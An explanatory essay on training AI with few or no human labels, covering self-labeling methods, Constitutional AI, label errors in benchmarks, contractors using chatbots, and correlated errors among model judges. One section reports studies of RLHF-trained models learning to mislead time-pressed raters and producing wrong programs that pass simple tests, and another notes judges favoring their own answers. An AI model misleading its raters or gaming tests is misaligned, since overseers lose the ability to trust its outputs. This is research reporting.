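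The pretrained model had an idea of what makes a poem good, but it didn't include a preference for poems about the sun. The model's labels could be coherent, but they reflected the taste it had picked up from its training text. Anthropic writes in its account of the research that the algorithm has no way to discover the preference for poems about the sun.

More computation or more poems wouldn't have helped. A proof checker wouldn't have helped either, because there is nothing to prove. The objection holds in full here because the correct label depends on a fact about one reader that isn't in the data.

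But a little information from the reader would fix this. Suppose the reader's taste is one of 1,000 simple rules, such as preferring poems that mention the sun, the sea or a dog, and each wrong rule agrees with the reader's choice on half the pairs. After ten labeled pairs, about one wrong rule would still fit by luck. After twenty, the chance that any did would be about one in a thousand. The reader could instead write "I like poems about the sun", which would settle every pair.

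The naming problem had two candidates, so a label or two could decide between them. Here there are a thousand, but each label still removes about half of those that remain, so about ten labels are enough. Some standards take many more labels to convey because nobody can list the candidates, let alone describe the right one in a sentence.

### When something else stands out more than truth

The sun is an extreme case, because the model had no way to guess what the reader wanted. More worryingly, a model may understand the task but label the data by a different criterion. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets to test how often this happens in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*.

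Canavan and colleagues took pairs of solutions to GSM8K problems, one right and one wrong, and asked which was more correct. In one version, they added a sentence to the prompt in which the user says a professor gave a particular answer. That answer matched one of the two solutions at random, so it was useless as evidence, but it lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 points. Adding odd punctuation to one of the solutions lowered accuracy by less than 5 points for most methods, and changing its tense lowered it by less than 2. They suggest that agreement with the professor stood out more to the model.

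Another dataset consisted of real political statements, each with two unrelated labels, one for factual accuracy and one for political leaning. When the prompt was about political leaning, every method labeled the statements by political leaning. When the prompt was about factual accuracy, the labels from nearly every method still matched political leaning more closely than accuracy. Those labels reflected a real and consistent division in the data, but not the one specified in the prompt.

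Instead of ICM, Canavan and colleagues used the method of feeding predictions back in as examples, which takes less compute and had given similar accuracy in the earlier comparison. They also tested CCS and several related techniques, including some that learned from labels on an easier task. ICM would probably have the same weakness, since labels based on political leaning can be just as predictable as labels based on truth, but someone would have to test it to be sure.

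A different test asked what the methods do when a question has no correct answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics solutions with political value statements, such as the claim that the right to bear arms is fundamental to personal liberty. A good method would give high scores to correct solutions, low scores to wrong ones, and scores in between to the value statements. They measured this with:

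relative confidence = ½ · (variance of the mathematics scores) / (variance of all scores, with each kind weighted equally)

If half the mathematics claims get a score of 1, the other half get −1, and every political statement gets 0, the relative confidence is 1. If the political statements also split between 1 and −1, it is 0.5. Every method that used no labels for the task itself scored below 0.6. Some of these methods ranked a correct mathematical solution above a wrong one more than 80% of the time, but their confidence was about as high on political statements as on mathematics claims.

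Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that the mixture is artificial, and the output of some methods depended mainly on which dataset an example came from. But such overconfidence would matter a great deal in training, because a "true" label looks the same on a value statement as on a sum. A model trained on both would learn a political opinion the same way it learns an arithmetic fact.

Combining several methods, or adding labels from an easier task, helped in some tests, but no combination was reliable. Canavan and colleagues also point out that people would most want such methods for tasks where they can't label the data themselves, and a failure in those tasks could go unnoticed.

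### The human input in "no human labels"

These experiments make it possible to list what people contributed to a method that used no human labels.

The pretraining text contributes most to what the model treats as a correct label. The model learned how people use "correct", "helpful" and "harmless" from billions of sentences they wrote. If most of those people shared a mistaken belief, or used a word in a way the engineer didn't intend, the labels would probably reflect that.

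The task description specifies which of the model's many concepts to apply. In the Claude experiment, it was only one sentence long, but it specified helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty rather than other qualities that could make a response better, such as brevity or wit. The political statements show that a description does not always determine which concept the model applies.

The consistency rule is another piece of human knowledge, though it looks like pure logic. Somebody had to notice that two different answers to the same sum can't both be right, while two different pieces of advice may both be good. The rule was essential on Alpaca, where the search nearly always gave every example the same label without it.

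People also chose the examples, and that choice matters. The standard tests contain roughly equal numbers of true and false claims. Canavan and colleagues tried a more realistic task, in which methods had to tell malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones after training on data that was at least 99% safe. None of the methods without labels ranked a malicious sequence above a safe one more than 75% of the time. An engineer would already need to know which sequences were malicious to build a balanced training set for such a task.

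Finally, people made the test labels. Without them, Wen and colleagues couldn't have known that ICM worked on Alpaca and failed on the poems, because the search has no step for checking whether its labels are correct.

All of this is human input, but it takes much less work than labeling every example. A task description and a consistency rule take the same work to write for 5,000 examples as for 5 million. The objection is right that the standard has to come from outside the system, but wrong if it assumes that people have to supply it by labeling each example.

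### Written principles in place of labels

If one sentence can replace thousands of labels, engineers can try to write down the standard for a correct label. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, which Bai and colleagues introduced in 2022, is the best-known attempt. Its "constitution" was a short list of principles in plain English, such as an instruction to choose the less harmful response.

The method has two stages. In the first, the model answers a prompt that invites a harmful response, such as a request for help breaking into a neighbor's house. It then criticizes its answer in light of one of the principles and rewrites it. After several rounds, the researchers fine-tune the model on the rewritten answers.

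In the second stage, the model writes two answers to each prompt. A model then picks the answer that better fits a given principle. The researchers use these choices as preference labels to train a reward model, which they then use in reinforcement learning. Using a model's preferences in this way is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF.

The principles replaced human labels only for harmlessness. People still supplied the preference labels for helpfulness, and the model that wrote the first answers had already learned from human feedback. Bai and colleagues chose the principles themselves and described the choice as fairly ad hoc.

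### Human feedback compared with AI feedback

In a 2023 paper, Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google asked people to judge models trained with preference labels from humans and models trained with labels from a language model. For summaries, the judges preferred the AI-feedback model to an ordinary fine-tuned model 71% of the time, and preferred the human-feedback model to the same fine-tuned model 73% of the time. In conversations meant to be helpful, the figures were 63% and 64%. In conversations meant to avoid harm, the judges found 88% of the AI-feedback model's responses harmless, compared with 76% for the human-feedback model and 64% for the fine-tuned model.

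In most of these experiments, a large model labeled data for a much smaller one, so the small model could have been learning from a more capable teacher. The researchers therefore also tried cases in which the two were the same size, and one in which the labeler was the same checkpoint the learner started from. In that case, the labeler rated each response directly on a scale from 1 to 10, and the learner trained on the ratings. Human judges still found the learner better after training than before.

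The same-checkpoint case is as close as preference training gets to the circular arrangement critics describe. A model judged its own kind of output, nobody checked its ratings, and people preferred the result. A generation-verification gap probably explains this, as in self-checked mathematics. But the model already had a standard before it rated anything, because it had been trained to follow instructions and the prompt specified what to look for in a response.

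These are averages over ordinary requests, and people agree about many of those. For example, a summary that leaves out the main point is worse than one that includes it, whoever is judging. The comparison is much less informative about requests where reasonable people would disagree.

### What a page of principles leaves undecided

There is a good case for replacing labels with principles. Principles are inexpensive, they apply to any number of examples, and anybody can read them. If a principle favored long answers, people could see that and object, but nobody could discover that annotators had favored long answers by looking through 100,000 preference labels. If the standard changes, an engineer can edit a sentence and have the model relabel everything.

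Recent work on moral judgments seems to strengthen this case, because it suggests that models already understand much of what such principles refer to. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, applied ICM to questions such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice. On a large collection of everyday judgments, all four models tested matched the human verdicts at least 81% of the time without having seen any of those verdicts. On a second benchmark, ETHICS, one small model's accuracy on everyday moral questions rose from 67% to 96%.

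Several annotators judged each scenario in ETHICS, and the dataset includes only the scenarios on which they largely agreed. The annotators all came from the United States, Canada and Britain. A score of 96% on ETHICS therefore means that the model can predict verdicts on which English-speaking annotators from three countries already agree. That is useful to know, but the discarded scenarios are the ones where a standard is needed to decide which label is correct.

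The same model did much worse at judging which of two experiences was more pleasant. ICM raised its accuracy on this task only from 49% to 60%. One pair in the benchmark describes an afternoon of hide and seek with a little brother. In one version he giggles whenever he is caught, and in the other he gets tired enough to take a nap without whining. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the low scores to the difficulty of weighing consequences. Another possible reason is that the question has no answer until somebody specifies whose pleasure counts.

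Another test of bias checked whether models affirm human rights for 213 groups of people. Some statements are about whether a group should have a certain right in an ideal world, and others are about whether it has that right now. With ICM, the models failed to affirm the right 4.1% of the time, compared with about 12% for the pretrained models and 10% for chatbots. But a model that denies a group currently has a right to equal pay could be accurately describing the law of a particular country. The benchmark counts this as an error because its designers decided that affirming the right mattered more. Someone else could reasonably have decided otherwise, and the model's labels can't settle who is right.

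A written principle has the same problem when two of its requirements conflict. Suppose the principle is to prefer the more helpful and harmless response, and a user asks which cleaning products give off poisonous gas when mixed. One response lists the combinations so that the user can avoid them, and the other declines to answer. The principle supports both, so the model has to weigh helpfulness against harmlessness, and it will do so based on its training, possibly very consistently. An engineer could add that the model should help unless the user clearly intends harm. That would settle this case but leave open what counts as "clearly".

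The reward models for Claude 4 Sonnet provide some evidence about how much human labels are still needed. A one-sentence standard worked better on average than 512 human labels, but it did little better than chance on the hardest chat comparisons, where thousands of human labels did help. This is one experiment with one very short description, and a longer set of principles might have narrowed the gap. Still, the result fits the idea that principles can replace most of the labels on easy cases, while people still have to decide many of the hard ones.

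Wen and colleagues suggest using ICM together with a constitution that people write, and they expect people to keep checking whether the model interprets it as intended. An engineer could begin by having the model label the same pairs under two wordings of the constitution that its writers consider equivalent. Where the labels differ, the wording has determined the label, and one of the writers needs to say which label they meant. The model could also misread both wordings in the same way, so the writers would have to label some of the pairs that received the same label under both.

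## How accurate and how independent human labels are

The writers of a constitution would label pairs by hand because they trust their own labels more than the model's. The circularity objection relies on the same trust, and assumes that people's labels are mostly right and made without the model's help. Researchers have measured how often people's labels are wrong. Whether people label without that help is harder to measure, and is less safe to assume now that professional labelers can use chatbots.

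### Errors in well-known test sets

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) looked for wrong labels in ten widely used image, text and sound datasets. They concentrated on test sets, whose labels researchers use to judge models.

One of the collections has 50 million examples, so the researchers used models to find suspicious labels. A model trained on other examples estimated the probability of each possible label, and the researchers compared the existing label's probability with that of the most likely alternative. A photo labeled "cheetah" would look very suspicious if the model gave "cheetah" a 5% chance and "tiger" 90%. Five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then checked each suspicious example, or a sample of them in the largest collections. A label counted as wrong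 if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it.

Workers checked the labels that a model had flagged as suspicious, and about half turned out to be wrong. The estimated error rate averaged at least 3.3% across the collections, ranging from 0.15% for a set of handwritten digits to about 10% for a set of sketches. In ImageNet, 2,916 of 50,000 labels were wrong. People didn't make all these mistakes, because some of the collections got their labels partly by automatic means. Carefully curated collections generally had fewer errors. But the workers saw only flagged labels. If the model had learned the same mistake as the original labelers, it would not have flagged the wrong label, and no worker would have checked it.

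Models learn such mistakes. Northcutt and colleagues found that on mislabeled examples, larger models matched the original wrong labels more often than smaller models did, and the corrected labels less often. Most of the errors were systematic, so they don't cancel out in training. Training on human labels can therefore reinforce errors, just as self-labeling can, although a fixed set of human labels doesn't get worse each round.

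### The correction of FrontierMath

Far more than 3% of experts' labels can be wrong when the problems are hard. FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted for the research organization Epoch AI. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days, so checking an answer is slow too.

In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed most of the flags were valid and promised a thorough human review before it released new scores. It released the corrected version on June 12. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, a total of 42% of the original 350. That is more than the first review flagged, so the later review evidently found further errors, though some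 may not have been fatal. Scores rose across the board while the models' rankings stayed broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a digest of Epoch AI's posts.

A wrong answer key does more damage in training than in testing. If the key is wrong, STaR's filter discards every correct solution and keeps any faulty one that matches the key. OpenAI's audits found that some software tests similarly reject working programs.

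For both FrontierMath and the older test sets, models flagged many of the possible errors and people decided which were real. This is some evidence that a model can be a useful check on labels, since the models' mistakes differed enough from the labelers' for the models to catch many labeling errors.

### Mistakes and disagreement

Some of Northcutt and colleagues' "errors" may not be errors at all. When a label failed the check, the workers sometimes agreed on a better one and sometimes couldn't agree on anything. The balance depended on the task:

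| Collection | Labels that failed the check | Workers agreed on the model's alternative | No majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (photos) | 2,916 | 49% | 21% |
| QuickDraw (sketches) | 1,870 | 56% | 30% |
| Amazon Reviews (ratings) | 732 | 41% | 59% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 725 | 24% | 76% |

(In the remaining ImageNet and QuickDraw cases, most workers thought that both labels applied or that neither did.)

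A photo of a tiger labeled "cheetah" is mislabeled, but careful readers can disagree about whether a film review is positive when it praises the acting and complains at length about the plot. The reviewer may know the answer, but five other readers may have no way to find out.

More time or better instructions should reduce mistakes, but they won't necessarily reduce disagreement. Suppose 70 of 100 readers prefer summary A to summary B, and each would give the same answer if asked again. Two readers picked at random will then disagree 42% of the time without either making a mistake. Asking more readers gives a better estimate of the 70%, but it doesn't make the other 30 wrong. If the training data records only "A is better", the model can't learn that readers were divided.

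This makes "human accuracy" hard to interpret on subjective tasks. In the ICM experiments, a model's own labels matched the majority opinion more often than single annotators' labels did. Some of those annotators may have been careless, but others may have had minority tastes. An engineer could check by asking the same people again with more time. Answers that change toward agreement were probably mistakes.

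### People who are misled by the model they rate

Raters can also be wrong because the model they rate has learned what convinces them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward model learns from people's ratings, so a wrong answer that looks right to them can get as high a reward as a right one.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two tasks with known answers. (Wen later led the work on ICM.) In the reading task, people had three minutes to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage, after reading a model's argument for one of them. In the programming task, they had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on tests they wrote. They earned more for correct verdicts. The reading task used two reward models, one trained on ratings of similar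 arguments and the other on general chatbot preferences.

| Task | Raters' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers accepted, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The reading task had only two possible answers, so random guessing would have been wrong 50% of the time, and the raters' "before" figure was only slightly better. The correct answers came from other people who had read the passages without a time limit, so most of the raters' errors were probably mistakes that more time would have prevented, rather than disagreement.

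The value of such ratings as labels depends on how often raters accept right and wrong answers. If half the answers are right, and raters accept 80% of the right ones and 46.7% of the wrong ones, then 63% of the accepted answers are right. If raters accept 70.2% of the wrong ones, that share falls to 53%, barely above the 50% before filtering.

Raters could also agree with each other and still be wrong. When people judged whether programs were correct, two people's verdicts had a correlation of 0.63 with each other but only 0.49 with whether the program was actually correct. The verdicts had a higher correlation, 0.59, with whether the program passed its two easiest tests. People wrote a few simple tests and trusted the result. A model trained with the two easiest tests as its reward produced wrong programs that also passed all of the raters' own tests.

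Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll have since cast doubt on the main finding after examining the code, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026). In the reading task, the reward model never saw the passage, and the model in training saw so little of it that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. The model couldn't learn to answer correctly without that information, so it isn't surprising that it learned to sound convincing.

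They reran the general-reward version with a newer model and the full passages, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. With the newer model and truncated passages, accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy didn't return. They attribute the whole effect to the missing text, but this last run suggests that the choice of model or another change in the setup also mattered.

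The critics didn't repeat the part with human raters. They also found shortened inputs in the programming task. But in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, they write that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect there. The original researchers reply on the same page that cutting off long inputs is common in practice. They withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate raters who have no time to check a long document.

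The critique makes it doubtful that ordinary RLHF produces misleading models at anything like this rate, but it matters less for the reliability of human labels. Wherever the misleading answers came from, raters with an incentive to be right accepted most of them in the reading task. However, the raters had little time, and Wen and colleagues didn't test how much better more skilled raters would have done.

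### What people are now paid to produce

AI companies seem to have noticed the limits of simple ratings. For a feature in The Verge and New York Magazine, the reporter Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 people who make training data. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 published a translation titled *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"). According to Dzieza, models trained on ratings had become good at sounding clever but remained unreliable, except in programming, where a computer can test whether code works. AI companies therefore set out to create comparable tests for other kinds of work, and have paid professionals billions of dollars to write them.

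The usual form is a rubric, a written list of criteria for a good response to one request. For an email refusing a refund, an expert might give 4 points for citing the right clause of the contract, 3 for stating the decision in the first paragraph, 2 for offering an alternative and 1 for apologizing no more than once. A model can then check any response against the list, and one that does everything except offer an alternative gets 8 out of 10. If the model in training writes 64 responses, the grading model makes all 256 judgments itself, four for each response.

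A rubric therefore works much like a constitution, in that a person supplies the standard and a model supplies the labels, but each rubric covers only one task. The model doesn't grade anything the expert forgot to write down, so a rude email could get 10 out of 10 if the rubric doesn't mention politeness. Brendan Foody, who runs the data company Mercor, argues in the Conversations with Tyler interview *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work* that AI labs need rubrics more than raw text. He has an interest in saying so because he sells rubrics, but the workers' accounts fit his description.

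Dzieza describes several related jobs. Some people write the ideal response to go with a rubric, and others explain every step that led to it in the style of a chatbot thinking aloud. Some write "stumpers", requests that current models fail. Teams of professionals spend days inventing the files of a fictional company, such as a mining firm considering a move into data centers, so that another team can write problems set in that company.

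In mathematics, people correct models' reasoning line by line. circe, in *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, describes how a friend did this for Outlier, a subsidiary of the data company Scale AI:

1. He wrote a problem with a single final answer and supplied the answer.
2. A model tried to construct a solution that reached it.
3. He marked the first wrong line and wrote a correct one.
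4. The model continued from there, and they repeated the process until the whole solution was right.

The model typically needed up to three or four corrections to reach a finished solution. In a 40-line solution, the mathematician might have written only four lines, but the model could not have finished without them. Other mathematicians had to approve each problem and answer. He was paid only for problems that the model could not solve quickly without his help.

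People still do simple quality checks. Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* describes a journalism graduate who reviews AI-generated videos and prompts for Meta and labels whether they meet the company's standards.

### Contractors who use chatbots

All this work is valuable because a person did it, but that person may have used a chatbot. The best measurements date from 2023. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (June 2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid workers on Mechanical Turk to summarize scientific abstracts. They used keystroke data and a program that recognizes machine-written text to estimate that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model.

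*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) describes a similar test in July with 168 workers on Prolific, a platform for research studies. The detector classified 55% of summaries as machine-written when the worker had pasted text, and 9% when the worker had not. Since 53% of the workers had pasted something, the detector classified about a third of all the summaries as machine-written. Summarizing is tedious for people and easy for chatbots, so chatbot use was probably less common in many other tasks at the time. These rates are also three years old, and chatbots have improved a great deal since.

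For *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (2026), Joseph Cox of 404 Media spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, some of which involve more than ten thousand people. All three said that reviewers may not use AI, and two said that people had lost their jobs for it. One said they see it "all the time". Mercor told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it catches. The dismissals show that some people do use AI, but the rate is unknown because nobody knows how many go undetected.

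Workers who use AI are difficult to catch, partly because they can disguise what they do. According to an internal document that Cox obtained, reviewers should look for an overall pattern instead of using AI detectors, which are unreliable. A retail expert told Dzieza that the time allowed for each of her stumpers had fallen from 8 hours to 5 and then to 3.5. She switched off her computer's monitoring software, asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to change a request so that they would fail it, and had another chatbot make the result sound more human.

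A label made without AI can still be useless. Another contractor told Cox that he or she either picks responses at random or deliberately picks the worst one. Random choices mostly add noise that training can average out, but deliberately bad choices push the model in the wrong direction.

### Why hidden self-labeling is worse

If a contractor uses ChatGPT to rate responses for ChatGPT's next version, the result is self-labeling. Using another company's chatbot is closer to distillation. In both cases, the training data records the chatbot's ratings as human judgments.

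Labels that workers copy from a chatbot may be good. Training on AI feedback has worked about as well as training on human feedback in some experiments, and a chatbot may well be more accurate than a tired person short on time. But an engineer who doesn't know which labels are machine-made can't treat them differently from human labels. In the spam example, each human label counted as much as thirty pseudo-labels, so a chatbot's guess pasted in by a worker would get that extra weight. The guess also comes without a confidence score, so the engineer can't discard doubtful guesses or recompute them when the model improves.

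Having several workers label each example doesn't help much if they all ask the same chatbot. If five people work independently and each is right 80% of the time, the majority is right 94% of the time. But if three of them paste the same chatbot's answer, that answer always wins, so if the chatbot is also right 80% of the time, the majority is too. At the rates that Veselovsky and colleagues estimated, at least three of the five workers would use a chatbot on between 20% and 43% of the examples. The workers would also agree more often, which a company would normally take as a sign of better labels.

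This matters even more for rubrics. When a chatbot writes the criteria and a model applies them, no person has set the standard for that task, even though the company paid for a person to do so. The scores could be very consistent, but the poems about the sun show how little consistency guarantees.

Labels that workers secretly copy from a model do the most damage in a test set. Suppose the spam filter marks every email from a bank as spam, and a test set contains 100 genuine emails from banks. If workers label the emails honestly, the test reveals 100 errors. If they secretly copy a third of the labels from the same filter, about 33 of those errors count as correct answers. Nobody would have used those labels to test the filter if they had known the filter produced them.

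## How many human labels it takes to trust machine labels

Without honest human labels, an engineer could only compare the filter's labels with other machine labels, from a second run of the same filter or from another company's model. The "no independent check" objection is that agreement between machine labels doesn't show they are right, and measurements of how often models share mistakes largely support it. But a few hundred honest human labels are often enough for a check, and the number needed hardly depends on how many labels the machine has made.

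### Why agreement doesn't measure accuracy

Suppose two spam filters are each right on 90% of emails. If their mistakes are unrelated, they agree on 82% of emails (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they make exactly the same mistakes, they agree on every email but are no more accurate. Disagreement is more informative because one filter must be wrong each time. If two filters disagree on 18% of emails, their error rates must add up to at least 18%, whereas agreement puts no upper limit on either rate.

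Many samples from one model share whatever bias that model has. Using several models helps only if they make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), using 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Each question had three wrong options, so two models that both missed it would pick the same wrong option a third of the time by chance. On average, they did so 60% of the time. Models from the same company shared more mistakes, but so did accurate models from different companies. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading others, weaker models scored too high because the mistakes they shared with that model counted as correct.

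We can express the cost of shared mistakes as an effective number of judges:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1) · ρ)

Here k is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Ten judges count as ten if ρ is 0 and as one if ρ is 1. The effective number never exceeds 1/ρ, however many judges we add.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had ten judges pick the better of two responses on 1,133 pairs with trusted answers. The judges were five small models, each used with two styles of prompt. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so together they provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. On a smaller set of pairs, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time. Although these three models came from different companies, their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they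 provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges.

Adding weaker models can make a panel more independent without making it more accurate. When Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five small ones, the effective number rose to 3.8, but the majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. A hundred people had labeled each of the 1,000 sentence pairs, and the most common human label counted as correct. The nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges, while the same calculation gave 5.8 for human annotators. The models' majority vote was right 72% of the time, whereas a majority vote of independent judges with the same individual error rates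 would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine models agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 29 of them.

Some of these errors may come from a different reading of the task. People often disagreed about the sentence pairs too, and about half of the errors on pairs that every model got wrong came from answering "contradiction" too readily. But adding more models with the same tendency wouldn't correct those errors by majority vote.

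The pattern appears in forecasting too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, so the three together gave about as much information as 1.2 independent forecasters. It cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people. That comparison is loose, because the human range comes from earlier research and because any well-informed forecasters will be wrong together when something unlikely happens.

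### Models that judge their own answers

A model that judges its own work may also favor it. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked their own and one another's answers to medical questions. All eight, including those with the weakest answers, ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 positions.

This preference can be partly justified. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used questions with known answers and found that when strong models preferred their own answers, those answers were often objectively better. Models still sometimes preferred their own wrong answers, particularly on questions they were bad at answering.

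Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, asked whether authorship matters even in those cases. They took comparisons in which the judge's own answer was the worse one and replaced it with a similarly inferior answer from another model. If the judge favors the substitute just as often, the likely cause is that the question is hard to judge. On one set of general requests, Qwen2.5-7B gave its own inferior answers an average probability of 37.6% of being better, but this was only 4.9 points more than it gave the substitutes. For Gemma 2 9B, 22.9 of the 43.5 points remained. About half of the earlier findings of self-preference stayed statistically significant. (The paper's abstract and introduction attach its headline figure of 89.6% to different quantities, so the overall size of the reduction is unclear.)

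The cause matters mainly for choosing a remedy, since a wrong answer gets approved either way. A second model can remove the first model's bias toward its own answers, but it won't help if the question is hard for both models.

### Judges that can't answer the question

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) examined how well a model judges responses to questions it can't answer. Finance professionals wrote 160 difficult questions with long answers, then judged 1,200 model responses to these and to some hard questions from an existing test. Without a reference answer, model judges agreed closely with the professionals only on questions that the judges could answer correctly themselves.

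Showing the judge an expert's answer largely solved the problem. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, agreed more closely with the professionals when given a human-written reference than the much stronger GPT-4o did with a model-written one. Writing references is a good use of an expert's time, because a model can use one reference answer to judge any number of responses to that question. The method doesn't help with questions that no expert has answered.

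### The arithmetic of a small audit

People can measure the overall quality of machine labels against a gold set, a small set of carefully made labels kept for this purpose. They build it by labeling examples picked at random from the machine-labeled collection, without seeing the machine's answers.

Suppose they label 400 examples and agree with the machine on 380, or 95%. The margin of error, at the usual 95% confidence level, is:

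1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05 / 400) ≈ 0.021

So the rate of agreement for the whole collection is probably between 93% and 97%. The size of the collection doesn't appear in the formula, so 400 labels are about as informative for ten million emails as for 10,000. But halving the margin to about 1 point would take 1,600 human labels.

The calculation is no longer valid if the engineer also uses those 400 labels to choose the labeling method. Suppose the engineer tries 20 prompts that each have a true accuracy of 95% and make unrelated mistakes. The best one will score about 97% by luck, so the engineer needs new labels to get an unbiased estimate of its accuracy.

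Researchers can also use the same gold set to check whether several judges make the same mistakes, as Hossain and colleagues recommend. They also used 100 trusted labels per dataset to choose between a plain majority vote and more complex rules. This procedure selected the plain majority vote on all eight outside datasets, which suggests that trusted labels are more useful for learning how far to trust a vote than for improving it.

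### Correcting 100,000 labels with 500

An audit can also correct a total. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts with the average of all the machine labels and adds the average correction that people made:

estimate = mean of all machine labels + mean of (human label − machine label) on the audited examples

Suppose a model labels 100,000 comments and calls 30% of them toxic. People label 500 of the comments, chosen at random. They find 30 that the model wrongly called toxic and 10 toxic ones that it missed. The model has therefore overcounted by 20 in 500, or 4 points, and the corrected estimate is 26%. Its margin of error is:

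1.96 × √(0.21 / 100,000 + 0.0784 / 500) ≈ 0.025

The first fraction is the uncertainty from the machine labels, which is tiny because there are so many. The second comes from the corrections and is fairly small because the correction is zero for 460 of the 500 comments. If we used only the 500 human labels, the margin would be 3.8 points instead of 2.5. Reducing the margin to 2.5 points with human labels alone would take about 1,200 of them.

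Bad machine labels can make the estimate less precise than one from the human labels alone. This would happen if the model were wrong on 30% of comments, because the corrections would vary more than the human labels do. Later versions of the method avoid this by giving poor machine labels less weight.

The saving is also limited when one model grades another. Kohli cites Dorner and colleagues (2025), who proved that if the judge is no more capable than the model it grades, no correction of this kind can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

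Prediction-powered inference corrects the total but not the individual labels. If the 500 comments are typical, the model has wrongly labeled about 6,000 comments toxic and missed about 2,000 toxic ones, and people have identified only 40 of these errors. The corrected total is good enough for a report on how common toxic comments are, but the labels are still not a clean training set.

### Where audits fail

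A random audit reveals little about rare mistakes. If people check 400 labels and find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 0.75%, or 750 errors in 100,000 comments. If 1% of comments are threats, a sample of 400 will include about four, and a model that misses every threat can still agree with people 99% of the time.

People could look for missed threats by checking more of the comments the model was unsure about. They would then have to weight each checked comment by one divided by its chance of being picked, so that the extra unsure comments don't distort the estimate. This method helps much less with threats that the model confidently labeled harmless.

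An audit also applies only to the kind of data it sampled. If people audit English comments from March, the result may not hold for Spanish comments or for the week of an election. In self-training, the model also changes between rounds, so a good result for the first round's labels doesn't guarantee that the third round's labels are good.

Sometimes the experts can't judge either. The finance professionals' verdicts in *No Free Labels* include "Not sure" as well as "Correct" and "Incorrect". For *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) had three specialists review test questions in ten areas of law, but most areas had only one specialist, so they have no figure for how often two specialists would disagree. Gold labels also contain mistakes. If 5% are wrong, a perfect machine will appear only 95% accurate.

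Even experts who could judge well may approve too many of the machine's labels if they see its verdict first. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* calls this the "rubber-stamping trap" and recommends that people take the lead in setting the criteria while software spares them repetitive reading. Otherwise, the audit would show high agreement partly because the machine had influenced the people checking it.

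### Comparing a model with human annotators

When annotators disagree, an audit has no single answer key. The alternative annotator test (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) compares the model with each annotator instead. At least three people label the same examples, and 50 to 100 examples are usually enough. The test leaves out one person at a time and checks, for each example, whether the model's label or that person's label is closer to the others' labels.

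Suppose the model does at least as well as one annotator on 88 of 100 comments, and the annotator does at least as well as the model on 92. The model is 4 points behind, but the test makes an allowance for its lower cost. Calderon and colleagues suggest an allowance of 20 points when the annotators are experts, 15 when they are skilled workers and 10 when they are crowd workers. The model wins if the data show that it is behind by less than the allowance. Here it would win comfortably with an allowance of 20 points, but 100 comments are too few to be sure with an allowance of 10. If the model wins against at least half the annotators, the test supports using it in their place.

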